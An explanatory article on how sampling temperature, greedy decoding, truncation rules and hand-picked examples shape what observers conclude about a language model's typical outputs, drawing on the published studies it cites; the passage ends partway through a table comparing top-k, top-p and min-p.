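# Sampling temperature and hand-selected outputs: how to find out what a language model typically does

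## How a language model produces text, and what "typical" can mean

A language model is a computer program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every text that could follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Software produces a reply by drawing at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can bring a different reply each time. What an observer learns about the model therefore depends on how people draw the replies and which ones they show. The best-known control over the draw is the sampling temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities beforehand. Selection matters too, since a person who publishes an example may have read twenty replies and kept one. Either decision can make a rare output look ordinary. People also make claims about what a model "typically" does without saying which of several quantities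 they mean, and those quantities can support opposite conclusions.

### From scores to a reply

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything it has produced so far, and computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers, the logits, are scores. A higher score means a likelier next token, but scores can be negative and they don't add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

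$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, raising $e$ to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. A gap of one point always makes the higher-scoring token about 2.7 times as likely as the lower. Temperature acts on the scores before this step, and a temperature of 1 leaves them as they are.

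The software then picks one token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the next position. The loop stops when the draw lands on a special token that marks the end, or when the text reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

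$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. If every token in a 200-token reply had a probability of one half, the reply would have a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Almost no long reply is likely word for word, even when its general meaning is nearly certain.

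Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, treat a language model's output as fully determined by the prompt and a string of pseudo-random numbers. If the prompt stays the same and the numbers change, the output changes. A prompt therefore fixes a distribution over outputs, and anyone who reads one reply has seen one draw from it. Most of the distribution remains unknown even with full access to the probabilities behind that draw. Open models can provide the complete list of token probabilities at every position, but as Mudireddy and colleagues point out, the list for the third token applies only to the first two tokens already drawn. Learning what would have followed a different opening word requires supplying that word or drawing again.

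### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is trained only to predict text, usually from a very large collection of human writing. Training raises the probability the model assigns to those texts, so its output distribution becomes an estimate of how such texts continue. A post-trained model is a base model trained further to follow instructions or to earn high ratings or rewards. Nearly every chatbot the public uses is post-trained.

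What the extra training aims at has an exact form in one common case, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect human preferences between replies, fit a reward function $r$ that predicts them, and train the model to score well on $r$ without straying too far from where it started. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, write the target of this training as

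$$p_{+}(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the model before this training, $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. Take two replies that were equally likely at the outset and whose rewards differ by one point. With $\beta = 1$ the better-rated reply becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Real training only approximates this target, but the formula shows why a post-trained model is a poor guide to what people write: its distribution is an estimate of human text multiplied by an estimate of what raters liked.

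The multiplication tends to leave fewer likely tokens at each step. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a quantity they call the branching factor, which expresses a model's average uncertainty per token as a number of equally likely next tokens. A branching factor of six, for example, means the next token is about as hard to predict as the roll of a six-sided die. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 model families, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024, the post-trained versions had branching factors two to five times lower than the base versions. At the start of a reply, the branching factor sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for five tokens, the number of equally likely openings would fall from about 250,000 to two or three.

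These figures describe a trimmed version of each model's distribution, because Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with top-p truncation at 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. This trimming removes more from a base model's spread-out distribution than from a post-trained model's concentrated one, so the true gap may well be wider. Such concentration is the background to mode collapse, where a model gives a few similar answers to questions that have many good ones.

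### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with a standard example, in which a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 is tossed 100 times. Each toss stands for a token, and the sequence of 100 tosses stands for an output.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times, the single most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of $0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40}$, or about $5.9 \times 10^{-30}$, which is about eleven million times smaller. Yet practically nobody who tosses this coin 100 times will see all heads, and almost everybody will see about 60, because only one sequence is all heads while about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences have exactly 60. Multiplying that number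 by the probability of each sequence gives an 8% chance of exactly 60 heads. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, puts the chance of a count between 50 and 70 at about 97%.

Information theory gives a way to state the difference without counting heads. The information content of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, which in base 2 comes out in bits, and rarer events carry more of it. Heads carries 0.74 bits and tails 1.32. The average over many tosses is $0.6 \times 0.74 + 0.4 \times 1.32$, or 0.97 bits a toss. This average is the entropy, $H$. A sequence of all heads carries only 0.74 bits a toss, well short of it. The typical set consists of the sequences that come close to the average, within some small margin $\varepsilon$:

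$$\left| -\frac{1}{N} \log_2 p(y) - H \right| < \varepsilon$$

With a margin of 0.06 bits per toss, the typical set for 100 tosses consists of the sequences with 50 to 70 heads, which together have about 97% of the probability. The all-heads sequence is not in the set because it differs from the entropy by 0.23 bits per toss. As the number of tosses grows, the typical set's share of the probability approaches 100%, however small the margin.

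A gambler might instead want to know how often the coin gives more than 65 heads, which happens in about 13% of trials. This is a rate, the share of draws that show a specified feature. The coin thus has three "typical" results, depending on the question.

| Sense of "typical" | Question | For the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Which exact output is more probable than any other? | All heads |
| Typical set | What range of outputs do draws nearly always come from? | Any sequence with roughly 60 heads |
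| Rate | How often do draws show a behaviour stated beforehand? | More than 65 heads in about 13% of trials |

### Modes that almost never turn up

Text behaves like the coin, but the effect is stronger. In a small example from Yoshida, a sentence has four slots, for a name, a verb, an adjective and a noun. Each slot takes one common word with probability 10%, or one of 90 rare words at 1% each. The most probable sentence uses all four common words, and it turns up about once in 10,000 draws. Describing the source by this sentence, its mode, would make it seem bland, but about 66% of draws contain no common word at all.

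For real models the mode is hard to find, because the number of possible outputs is enormous. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found it for LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from that year, using an exhaustive search that abandons unpromising branches early. For 70.7% of the 1,000 instructions they tested, the base model's most probable reply was empty. Two post-trained versions had an empty mode less often, for 16% of prompts (Alpaca) and 7.7% (Guanaco). Some of the non-empty modes were also odd, such as a copy of the prompt. When the base model's mode was sensible, the prompt was usually a request for a fact with one right answer.

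An empty reply can be more probable than any single good reply because the good replies split their probability among so many texts. Suppose, as Yoshida and colleagues do, that a scientific paper could have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. Each then has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. If one training example in a trillion is junk, spread evenly over ten junk texts, each junk text has a probability of $10^{-13}$, more than $10^{17}$ times that of any good abstract. A model that learned this data perfectly would have junk as its mode, but sampling from it would produce junk about once in a trillion draws.

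Much higher levels of contamination do occur. Yoshida found that in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that researchers use to train translation systems, about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs had German text but no English text. This makes the empty text the most frequent English "sentence" in the set. A bad mode is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned badly, and no evidence that it often produces bad outputs.

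The mode can also look far better than most draws. In another example from Yoshida and colleagues, each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A draw contains ten mistakes on average, and only about three in 100,000 draws contain none, yet the most probable text has no mistakes. Yoshida suggests that a modal translation may suit technical documentation, where standard wording is desirable, but not fiction.

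Greedy decoding, often called temperature 0, takes the most probable next token at every step, but it may not find the mode either. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that ten equally likely endings can follow A but only one can follow B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an output with probability 0.06, while the mode starts with B and has probability 0.4. Someone who runs a model once at temperature 0 therefore can't claim to have found its most likely answer.

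### Why probable text can be poor text

Before 2022, researchers had noticed that human readers rate a model's texts more highly as their probability rises, up to a point, after which the ratings fall. This is called the probability-quality paradox because one would expect a model trained on human writing to give its highest probabilities to text that reads like human writing. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. People write to convey information, so human text should carry about an average amount of it, since text with much less is dull and text with much more is hard to follow.

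They tested the idea on two tasks in English, story writing with a version of GPT-2 and news summaries with a model named BART, both small by present standards. For each prompt they drew 100 outputs to estimate the model's entropy. They produced texts with several decoding methods, from greedy to fully random, and had five people rate each of 200 examples per method and task. The information content of both human-written texts and the top-rated machine texts clustered around the model's entropy. The worst-rated texts tended to carry much less information, meaning they were too probable under the model. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy also got significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range.

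That supports the half of the hypothesis about text that is too predictable better than the half about text that is too surprising. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts carried more information than the favoured range, because most decoding methods tend to produce probable text. Meister and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

Meister and colleagues applied the idea to single words in *Locally Typical Sampling*. They compared the information in each word of human texts with the information expected under the model's distribution at that point, and found that the differences clustered near zero. They used this finding to design a truncation rule that keeps the tokens whose information is closest to the expected value.

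The classical theorem about typical sets also assumes a process whose statistics stay the same over time and which never gets stuck. A language model that stops at an end token doesn't meet these conditions. Meister and colleagues acknowledged this and used the typical set only as an analogy for the paradox. Mudireddy and colleagues later proved a version without those assumptions, which requires only a minimum value for non-zero token probabilities, such as $10^{-10}$. They showed that as a sampled text gets longer, its average information per token converges on the average entropy of the distributions from which its tokens were drawn.

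This version compares each text with the model's uncertainty along that text's own path, so the standard differs from text to text. A predictable list and a piece of free verse can both be typical, even though the list carries far less information per token. Yang and colleagues plotted the average information per token and the average uncertainty for a post-trained Llama-3 model and saw the gap between them close as outputs got longer.

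Always choosing the most likely token usually produces text that falls outside the typical set, for the same reason that a sequence of all heads does. Yoshida notes an exception for distributions with very low entropy. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one token at every step, the mode and an ordinary sample are almost the same. Some post-trained models come close to this on some prompts.

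Post-training also changes the paradox. Taking logarithms in the formula for $p_{+}$ above shows that the log-probability of a reply under the post-trained model equals its log-probability under the original model, plus its reward divided by $\beta$, minus a constant. Averaged over many draws, the log-probability under the post-trained model settles near a fixed value, as it does for the coin. A collection of draws with a higher average reward must therefore have a lower average log-probability under the original model. Tan and colleagues derived this trade-off and confirmed it on open models, where they could move along it by changing how they sampled. It means that a text can be ordinary for the post-trained model but rare for the original one. Their measure of "quality" is a reward function's score, and the result concerns averages over collections of replies, so it doesn't justify judging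 a single reply by how improbable it is.

### Rates

The typical set is defined only by probability, and an apology and an insult can have the same log-probability. If a chatbot insults its user in one reply out of fifty, most of the insulting replies will be in the typical set along with the polite ones. Someone who wants to know whether a model refuses, flatters, lies or gives dangerous instructions needs to measure how often it does so, and has to define the behaviour precisely enough that two readers would count the same samples.

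Yoshida reports a small count of this kind. In July 2023 he asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for a sonnet about natural language processing, and collected 20 replies. Eighteen (90%) began with "Upon" and the other two with "In the realm". Seven (35%) had the word "realm" in their first line. A reader can learn something about how the model wrote from these rates without knowing the probability of any whole sonnet.

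Yoshida also states the general point that if $A(y)$ is an attribute of an output, such as its length or whether it contains an insult, the most common value of $A$ among draws need not be its value at the mode. The most common length of a model's replies might be 300 words while its most probable reply is empty. Rates have to be estimated from draws, because the mode can have an attribute that is rare among them or lack one that is common.

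### Representative of what?

A sample of outputs can be representative in two ways that people easily confuse. It can match the model's own output distribution, so that a behaviour with a 10% probability appears in about 10% of the sample, or it can match something outside the model, such as human writing or the views and habits of some human population. Unselected outputs sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation are representative in the first sense, apart from chance variation, whatever their quality.

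Text typical of a base model would match typical human text if the model had learned human text perfectly. No model has, which is why Meister and colleagues use separate symbols for the human distribution and the model's estimate of it. They cite earlier findings that readers judged plain random samples incoherent, and they offer their truncation rule as a way to compensate for the model's shortcomings. If the rule works, the resulting text is closer to human text and further from what the model's own probabilities would produce. A developer may want that, but a researcher who wants to know how good the model's distribution is should not use the rule, because it hides the errors under study.

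A model's typical answer can differ completely from what is typical of the population it is asked to represent. Suppose that 30% of a country's adults support a policy, but a model asked to answer as one of them expresses support in ten draws out of ten. Those draws are a fair sample of the model's answers, but they misrepresent opinion in the country. Resembling people is also not always the goal. In Yoshida's example of a system that replies to Reddit comments, a simulation of Reddit users should include jokes and insults, but a helpful assistant should leave them out. Whether a reply is an error therefore depends on which system the developer intended to build.

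### Typical for which prompts, and under which settings

A model's output distribution depends on the prompt, so its typical behaviour can only be defined for a given set of prompts. Yang and colleagues compute a branching factor for each prompt and then average over a dataset, and their results differ from one task to the next. The rate of a behaviour also depends on the prompts. If a model shows some behaviour in half its draws on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, the rate is 0.5% over the whole set and 50% on the prompts that trigger it. Both numbers are correct and either could be reported as the headline figure, so a claim about how often a model does something is incomplete without the choice of prompts and the weight given to each.

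The setting is the other part. A claim about what the model has learned calls for studying the unmodified distribution, at temperature 1 with no truncation and no instructions beyond the prompt. If the claim is about what customers will see, one has to study the product, with the company's choice of temperature and truncation, its standing instructions, and any filter that blocks replies. Evidence about one applies to the other only as far as somebody has checked. Yoshida similarly points out that benchmark results based on single outputs evaluate the model and the decoding method together, so either may be the cause of a poor score. He reports the model, prompt, date and number of draws for his own sonnet count, but not the temperature, so a reader can't tell how far the 18 sonnets that began with "Upon" reflect GPT-4's own probabilities and how far they reflect the temperature setting.

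## Setting the temperature

To separate a model's own tendencies from the effect of the temperature setting, we need to know how temperature changes the probabilities. The rule is one line of algebra, but its effect on whole replies is harder to predict. Contrary to common belief, a low temperature does not always favour a model's most probable texts, and a high one does not always bring more variety.

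### The formula

At each step the software takes the model's probability for every token, raises it to the power $1/T$, and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1 again:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that dividing every logit by $T$ before the softmax gives the same result as raising each of the original probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. Someone who has only the probabilities can therefore apply a temperature without knowing the logits.

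Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $T = 0.5$ the power is 2, so the software squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each square by their sum, 0.46. At $T = 2$ it takes square roots instead.

| Temperature | Likeliest token | Middle token | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
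| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Very high | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Tokens keep the same ranking by probability at every temperature above zero, but the ratios between their probabilities change. The most likely token is 6 times as probable as the least likely at $T = 1$, 36 times at $T = 0.5$ and about 2.4 times at $T = 2$. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so "temperature 0" by convention means taking the most likely token.

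The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics. In the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution, the probability that a system is in a state with energy $E$ is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. If a token's energy is the negative of its logit, this is the softmax formula with temperature. A very cold system is almost always in its lowest-energy state, and a very hot one is about equally likely to be in any of its states. Statisticians used the same exponent without the physics. The earliest case Mattei and Loureiro found is from 1958, when Cox fitted it to yes-or-no predictions to test whether the stated probabilities varied too much or too little. An exponent of 1 meant they needed no correction.

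The main danger of high temperatures is that many unsuitable tokens, each very unlikely, can together become likely. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only ten make sense at some point in a text. At $T = 1$, the model splits 99% of the probability equally among those ten and 1% equally among the other 99,990, so each unsuitable token has a probability of about one in ten million. Raising the temperature increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor. The combined probability of the unsuitable tokens rises to 9% at $T = 1.2$, 50% at 1.5 and 91% at 2. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 cuts it to about 0.003%.

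### Tokens and whole texts

The formula adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time, which is different from sharpening the distribution over complete texts. In the earlier example, A (probability 0.6) leads to ten equally likely endings and B (0.4) leads to one. At $T = 0.5$ the software squares the probabilities of the first tokens to get 0.36 and 0.16, which gives B a share of 0.16/0.52, or 31%. Squaring the probabilities of the eleven complete texts instead gives 0.16 for the B text and 0.0036 for each A text. The ten A texts total 0.036, so B's share is 0.16/0.196, or 82%.

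| Setting | The B text | Each A text |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 6% |
| Temperature 0.5, token by token | 31% | 6.9% |
| The same sharpening of whole texts | 82% | 1.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% for one, 0% for the rest |

Lowering the temperature made the most probable text less likely.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a "common misconception" that the two operations are the same, and their proof shows where they part. Let $a$ be a possible next token and let the sums run over all complete texts $y$ that continue with it. The weight each method gives to $a$, before rescaling, is

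$$\text{token by token: } \Big(\sum_{y} P(y)\Big)^{1/T} \qquad\qquad \text{whole texts: } \sum_{y} P(y)^{1/T}$$

Token-level temperature adds up the probabilities of a token's continuations and then applies the power, so a token with many unlikely continuations counts as much as a token with one likely continuation of the same total probability. Sharpening whole texts applies the power first, which gives less weight to a token whose probability is split among many continuations. In the example, A gets a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$ from the first method and $10 \times 0.06^2 = 0.036$ from the second. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), proves that the two methods can produce almost entirely different texts even when the texts are only two tokens long.

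Sharpening whole texts is hard in practice, because rescaling needs a sum over every possible text. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, called the usual method "myopic" and trained models to approximate the whole-text version. Karan and Du instead start from a draft, pick a random position, regenerate everything after it, and keep the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two texts are. With this procedure, base models did nearly as well as models trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, and sometimes did better on other tasks. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that the procedure takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on one set of maths problems. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that methods of this kind fail to sample the intended distribution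 accurately with a realistic amount of computation. The temperature setting in ordinary software works only at the token level.

The same example shows that a higher temperature can reduce variety. Entropy rises with temperature for a single choice among fixed options, but Mattei and Loureiro dispute that it must for texts of several tokens. Expressed as a number of equally likely texts, the entropy of the A and B texts is 9.1 at $T = 0.5$, 7.8 at $T = 1$ and 7.1 at $T = 2$. It falls because a higher temperature makes B more likely, and B has only one ending. Real prompts can have this structure when a less likely opening leads to fixed wording.

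### Small preferences and greedy decoding

If a model answers "yes" with probability 55% and "no" with 45% at $T = 1$, greedy decoding answers "yes" every time. Lowering the temperature raises the share of "yes" gradually, to 60% at $T = 0.5$, 73% at 0.2 and 88% at 0.1. A reader who sees only greedy results can't tell whether the model gives "yes" a probability of 55% or 100%.

Running more prompts doesn't fix this. If the 55% preference for "yes" holds on each of 100 different prompts, greedy decoding gives 100 "yes" answers, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a firm view. A model whose preference for "yes" moves from 49% to 51% after an update would appear to have reversed its opinion. Greedy decoding also hides rare answers. A one-word answer with a 2% probability on every prompt never appears, although users of a product that samples at temperature 1 would see it on average once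 in fifty replies.

A low temperature can make a common behaviour rarer, so we can't assume that it exaggerates what a model usually does. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* (Stewart, 2016) gives an example. Someone who is asked what day it is says "I don't know" 30% of the time and names each of the seven days 10% of the time. A model that has learned these habits perfectly reproduces them at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ it says "I don't know" 56% of the time, and under greedy decoding it always does. The person names a day 70% of the time, but that probability is split among seven separate tokens, each less likely than "I don't know".

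Stewart then changes only the wording. If the person had said "I do know" instead of naming the day, $T = 0.5$ would have raised the share of knowing answers from 70% to 84.5%. The bias therefore depends on how many ways a behaviour can be worded. If a chatbot refuses in 30% of draws, always with the same sentence, and its helpful replies open in many different ways, it could refuse most of the time at a low temperature. If its helpful replies all opened with "Sure", the same setting would make refusals rarer. Correcting a low-temperature rate for this bias requires knowing how the probability is divided among the wordings.

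### Temperature 1 as the reference setting

The reason to measure at temperature 1 is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The share of samples that show a behaviour then estimates the probability the model gives that behaviour, with no adjustment for wording or for the number of steps. These are also the probabilities that training adjusted. Any other temperature needs a justification, and a researcher who is free to choose one can raise or lower the reported rate without changing the model.

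One objection to temperature 1 is that it lets in errors from the tail, the many tokens that are each very unlikely. In the example with 100,000 tokens, where unsuitable tokens have 1% of the probability at each step, only 13% of 200-token texts would contain none of them, compared with more than 99% at temperature 0.7. One bad token can also make the rest of the text worse, since the model bases each new token on the text so far.

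Human ratings support the objection, at least for older models. Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, used a small network trained on film subtitles to write ten replies to each of 100 lines of dialogue, and collected three ratings of each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replies averaged 0.758 for fluency at temperature 0.7 and 0.550 at temperature 1. Replies written by people averaged 0.795. Scores for interest were almost the same at both temperatures (0.388 and 0.386), so the extra randomness made the replies less fluent without making them more interesting to raters. Sampling at temperature 1 from only the ten most likely tokens, a form of truncation, raised fluency to 0.745.

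This is a good reason to serve text at a lower temperature, but it is a weaker objection to measuring at temperature 1, because lowering the temperature only hides the errors. The penalty is also probably smaller for current chatbots, since Yang and colleagues showed, using branching factors, that post-training leaves fewer likely tokens at each step.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) raises a different objection, that no temperature is a natural choice that guarantees the best results. The study compared models' answers with those of survey respondents from various social groups. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, was given descriptions of the people it was to imitate, but its answers varied less than those of real respondents even at high temperatures. The study used 0.9 as a compromise between matching people's answers and avoiding invalid replies. Temperature 1 is not special for this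 purpose, because the goal is to match a human population.

The objection from products is stronger. If a company runs its chatbot at 0.7, rates at temperature 1 describe replies that its customers never see, and the day-of-the-week example shows that those rates can be higher or lower than the ones at the product's setting. Some models don't let the researcher choose the temperature. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compared models' ratings of emotions with human norms, reports that one of its models, a reasoning model, accepted only the default. Where a researcher can sample both at the product's settings and at temperature 1, doing both is worthwhile, because the gap between the two rates shows how much of a behaviour is due to the setting.

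Greedy decoding remains popular because it needs one run per prompt and gives nearly the same output each time, which makes it useful for checking that software works. However, it can't estimate how often a model responds in a particular way to a single prompt.

### Raising the temperature to get variety

Writers and software guides often describe temperature as a creativity control. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), using Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta chatbot model from 2023. They gave it one prompt, "Write a story.", at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Thirty-six people, most with no experience writing or reviewing fiction, each read five of 31 stories. On five-point scales, they rated how novel and how typical each story was compared with a separate story generated by greedy decoding, how coherent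 it was, and how hard it was to follow.

Novelty rose by 0.308 points for each unit of temperature, with a standard error of 0.138, so going from 0 to 2 would add about 0.6 points. Stories also became harder to follow, by 0.240 points per unit, with a standard error of 0.122, barely reaching the usual threshold for statistical significance. Typicality and cohesion showed no clear relationship with temperature. Peeperkorn and colleagues also generated 100 stories at each temperature and compared their meanings numerically. Stories from higher temperatures covered much the same range as those from lower temperatures. The researchers concluded that a higher temperature mainly raises the chance of finding an unusual story in a small sample.

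These results are an especially weak test of high temperatures. To keep the text coherent, the researchers allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step at every temperature, so less likely tokens could not be chosen even at a temperature of 2. They also acknowledge that one prompt and five stories per temperature is a very small sample. The study is still evidence against the idea that raising the temperature a lot makes output much more creative, at least for that model.

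*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) explains why the gain may be so small. The paper separates two measures that people tend to conflate as "diversity". Precision is the share of a model's outputs that would be plausible in some reference collection, such as human stories or correct programs. Recall is the share of the reference collection that the model's outputs cover. Random strings of letters are extremely diverse, but their recall is practically zero because no reference text looks like them.

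At most points in a text, only a few tokens fit the grammar and meaning, but the softmax function gives every token some probability. Verine and colleagues estimated the number of acceptable tokens by counting how many a strong model needed to reach 90% of the probability. The result was 0.03% of the vocabulary for a set of programming problems and 3.86% for story prompts. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the acceptable tokens to the rest. At very high temperatures, all strings of 200 tokens become about equally likely, so an output of that length is almost never a story.

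Verine and colleagues trained a model on a toy task, writing multiplications of two-digit numbers modulo 97, such as 12 × 34 = 20. The model can choose any two numbers, but each pair has only one correct result. The researchers deliberately made some first digits rare in the training data. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, which brings back numbers with rare first digits but also produces wrong results. Because the same temperature applies to both the first digit and the result, recall rose at first as the temperature increased, then fell to zero.

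On harder tasks, raising the temperature brought little or no extra recall before recall declined. The team ran versions of Llama 3.1 on 165 competition programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They measured precision as the share of programs that were correct, and recall as the chance that at least one of 100 programs was correct minus the chance that a single program was. Lower temperatures improved precision but reduced recall, except in one model whose precision did not change with temperature. The team proposes training the model for wider coverage and then lowering the temperature if necessary. With one such training method, a small model's recall on story prompts rose from 8.9 to 12.6 at almost the same precision. Another model gained far more recall but lost a good deal of precision.

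*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) later tested twelve temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0 on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. The chance that at least one of 100 programs passed rose to 91% at a temperature of 2.6, then dropped steeply near 3.0. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the highest usable temperature probably depends on how little probability the model gives to its tail of unsuitable tokens. If those tokens in the 100,000-token example had started with a total probability of one in a million instead of 1%, they would have only 0.2% at $T = 1.5$, not 50%. The passing programs were still similar in structure. At the best temperature, they scored 0.175 on a measure of structural difference, compared with 0.264 for a version of the model trained to avoid repeating itself, and no temperature closed that gap.

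Setting the temperature so that a model's outputs are as varied as human text doesn't make their content match. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that the open model OLMo was as varied as its training text at a temperature of about 1.9, but its outputs at that setting were less plausible than the training text on two separate measures.

Developers who can check many attempts and keep the best may still gain from a high temperature. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) finds that a high temperature can make a set of attempts more useful while making a single attempt worse. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that the best temperature varies with the question and the number of attempts, although one well-chosen value usually works almost as well. Developers can use such tuning to build a better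 system, but they learn little from the best temperature about what the model typically does.

### When the temperature makes little difference

Some studies report that their conclusions hold at any temperature, and it helps to check what they measured. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 possible destinations, and asked them to write out a probability for each destination. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B. They tested ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 with three airports and two travellers, repeating each combination ten times, for 600 calls in all.

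| Measure | At 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different destinations over ten replies | 30.5 | 33.2 | 41.8 |
| Probability of the top five together | 57% | 54% | 49% |
| Overlap between top-five lists (1 = identical) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The effects were statistically clear but modest, and the averages did not change steadily. Changing the model mattered much more. Huang and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter Llama models agreed on the top destination for only 30% of travellers. Repeating the experiments with greedy decoding did not change the main findings.

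However, the stable output was a list of numbers that the model typed. Temperature affects which digits and airport names the software draws, but it doesn't sharpen a probability that the model has written as text. In a pilot test, Huang and colleagues asked the same model to name one destination from Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, all 300 draws named Chicago O'Hare. At temperature 1, 97% did, and the rest named Midway, Chicago's other airport. The written lists named about 35 destinations at both settings. Huang and colleagues regard the single-choice method as a failure for their purposes because it misses most of the structure in the lists. But the single-choice draws show where the model typically sends a traveller, and the lists are a poor guide to that.

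Temperature can have just as little effect on scores for factual questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four open models on 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, with everything else unchanged. The share of questions on which a model recalled the complete answer changed by less than half a percentage point, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. This suggests that temperature matters little for a score averaged over many questions, but individual answers may still have changed, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

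A result can also look stable because failed replies were excluded from it. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, higher temperatures mostly changed the format and length of replies and hardly affected the ratings. One model, Phi, became so wordy at high temperatures that it stopped giving ratings, and the researchers dropped those replies from the data. An average over the remaining replies describes only the cases in which the model still followed the instructions, so a comparison across temperatures needs to include the number of unusable replies at each one.

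## Cutting off unlikely tokens with top-k, top-p and min-p

When unsuitable tokens have 1% of the probability at each step, as in the earlier example, 87% of 200-token texts contain at least one of them. Lowering the temperature makes them rarer, but it also favors the most likely suitable tokens more strongly. With truncation, the software sets the probability of the least likely tokens to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and draws from those. The probabilities of the remaining tokens keep the same ratios to one another.

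Truncation rules use only the tokens' probabilities, so they can't separate senseless tokens from sensible but unusual ones. Every rule therefore also removes some good text the model would otherwise have produced.

### The rules, step by step

Suppose that at some point in a text a model gives six tokens the probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03.

Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, the k most probable, and discards the rest. With k set to 2, it keeps the tokens with probabilities 0.50 and 0.20.

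Top-p keeps tokens in order from most to least likely until their total probability reaches p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling. With p set to 0.9, the running total is 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and then 0.93, so top-p keeps four tokens.

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2025) proposed min-p in *Turning Up the Heat*. The software multiplies the most likely token's probability by the min-p setting and discards every token whose probability is below the result. With a setting of 0.2 and a highest probability of 0.50, the cut-off is 0.10, and three tokens remain. Their probabilities add up to 0.85, so the software divides each by 0.85 before drawing a token.

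| Model's probability | After top-k of 2 | After top-p of 0.9 | After min-p of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
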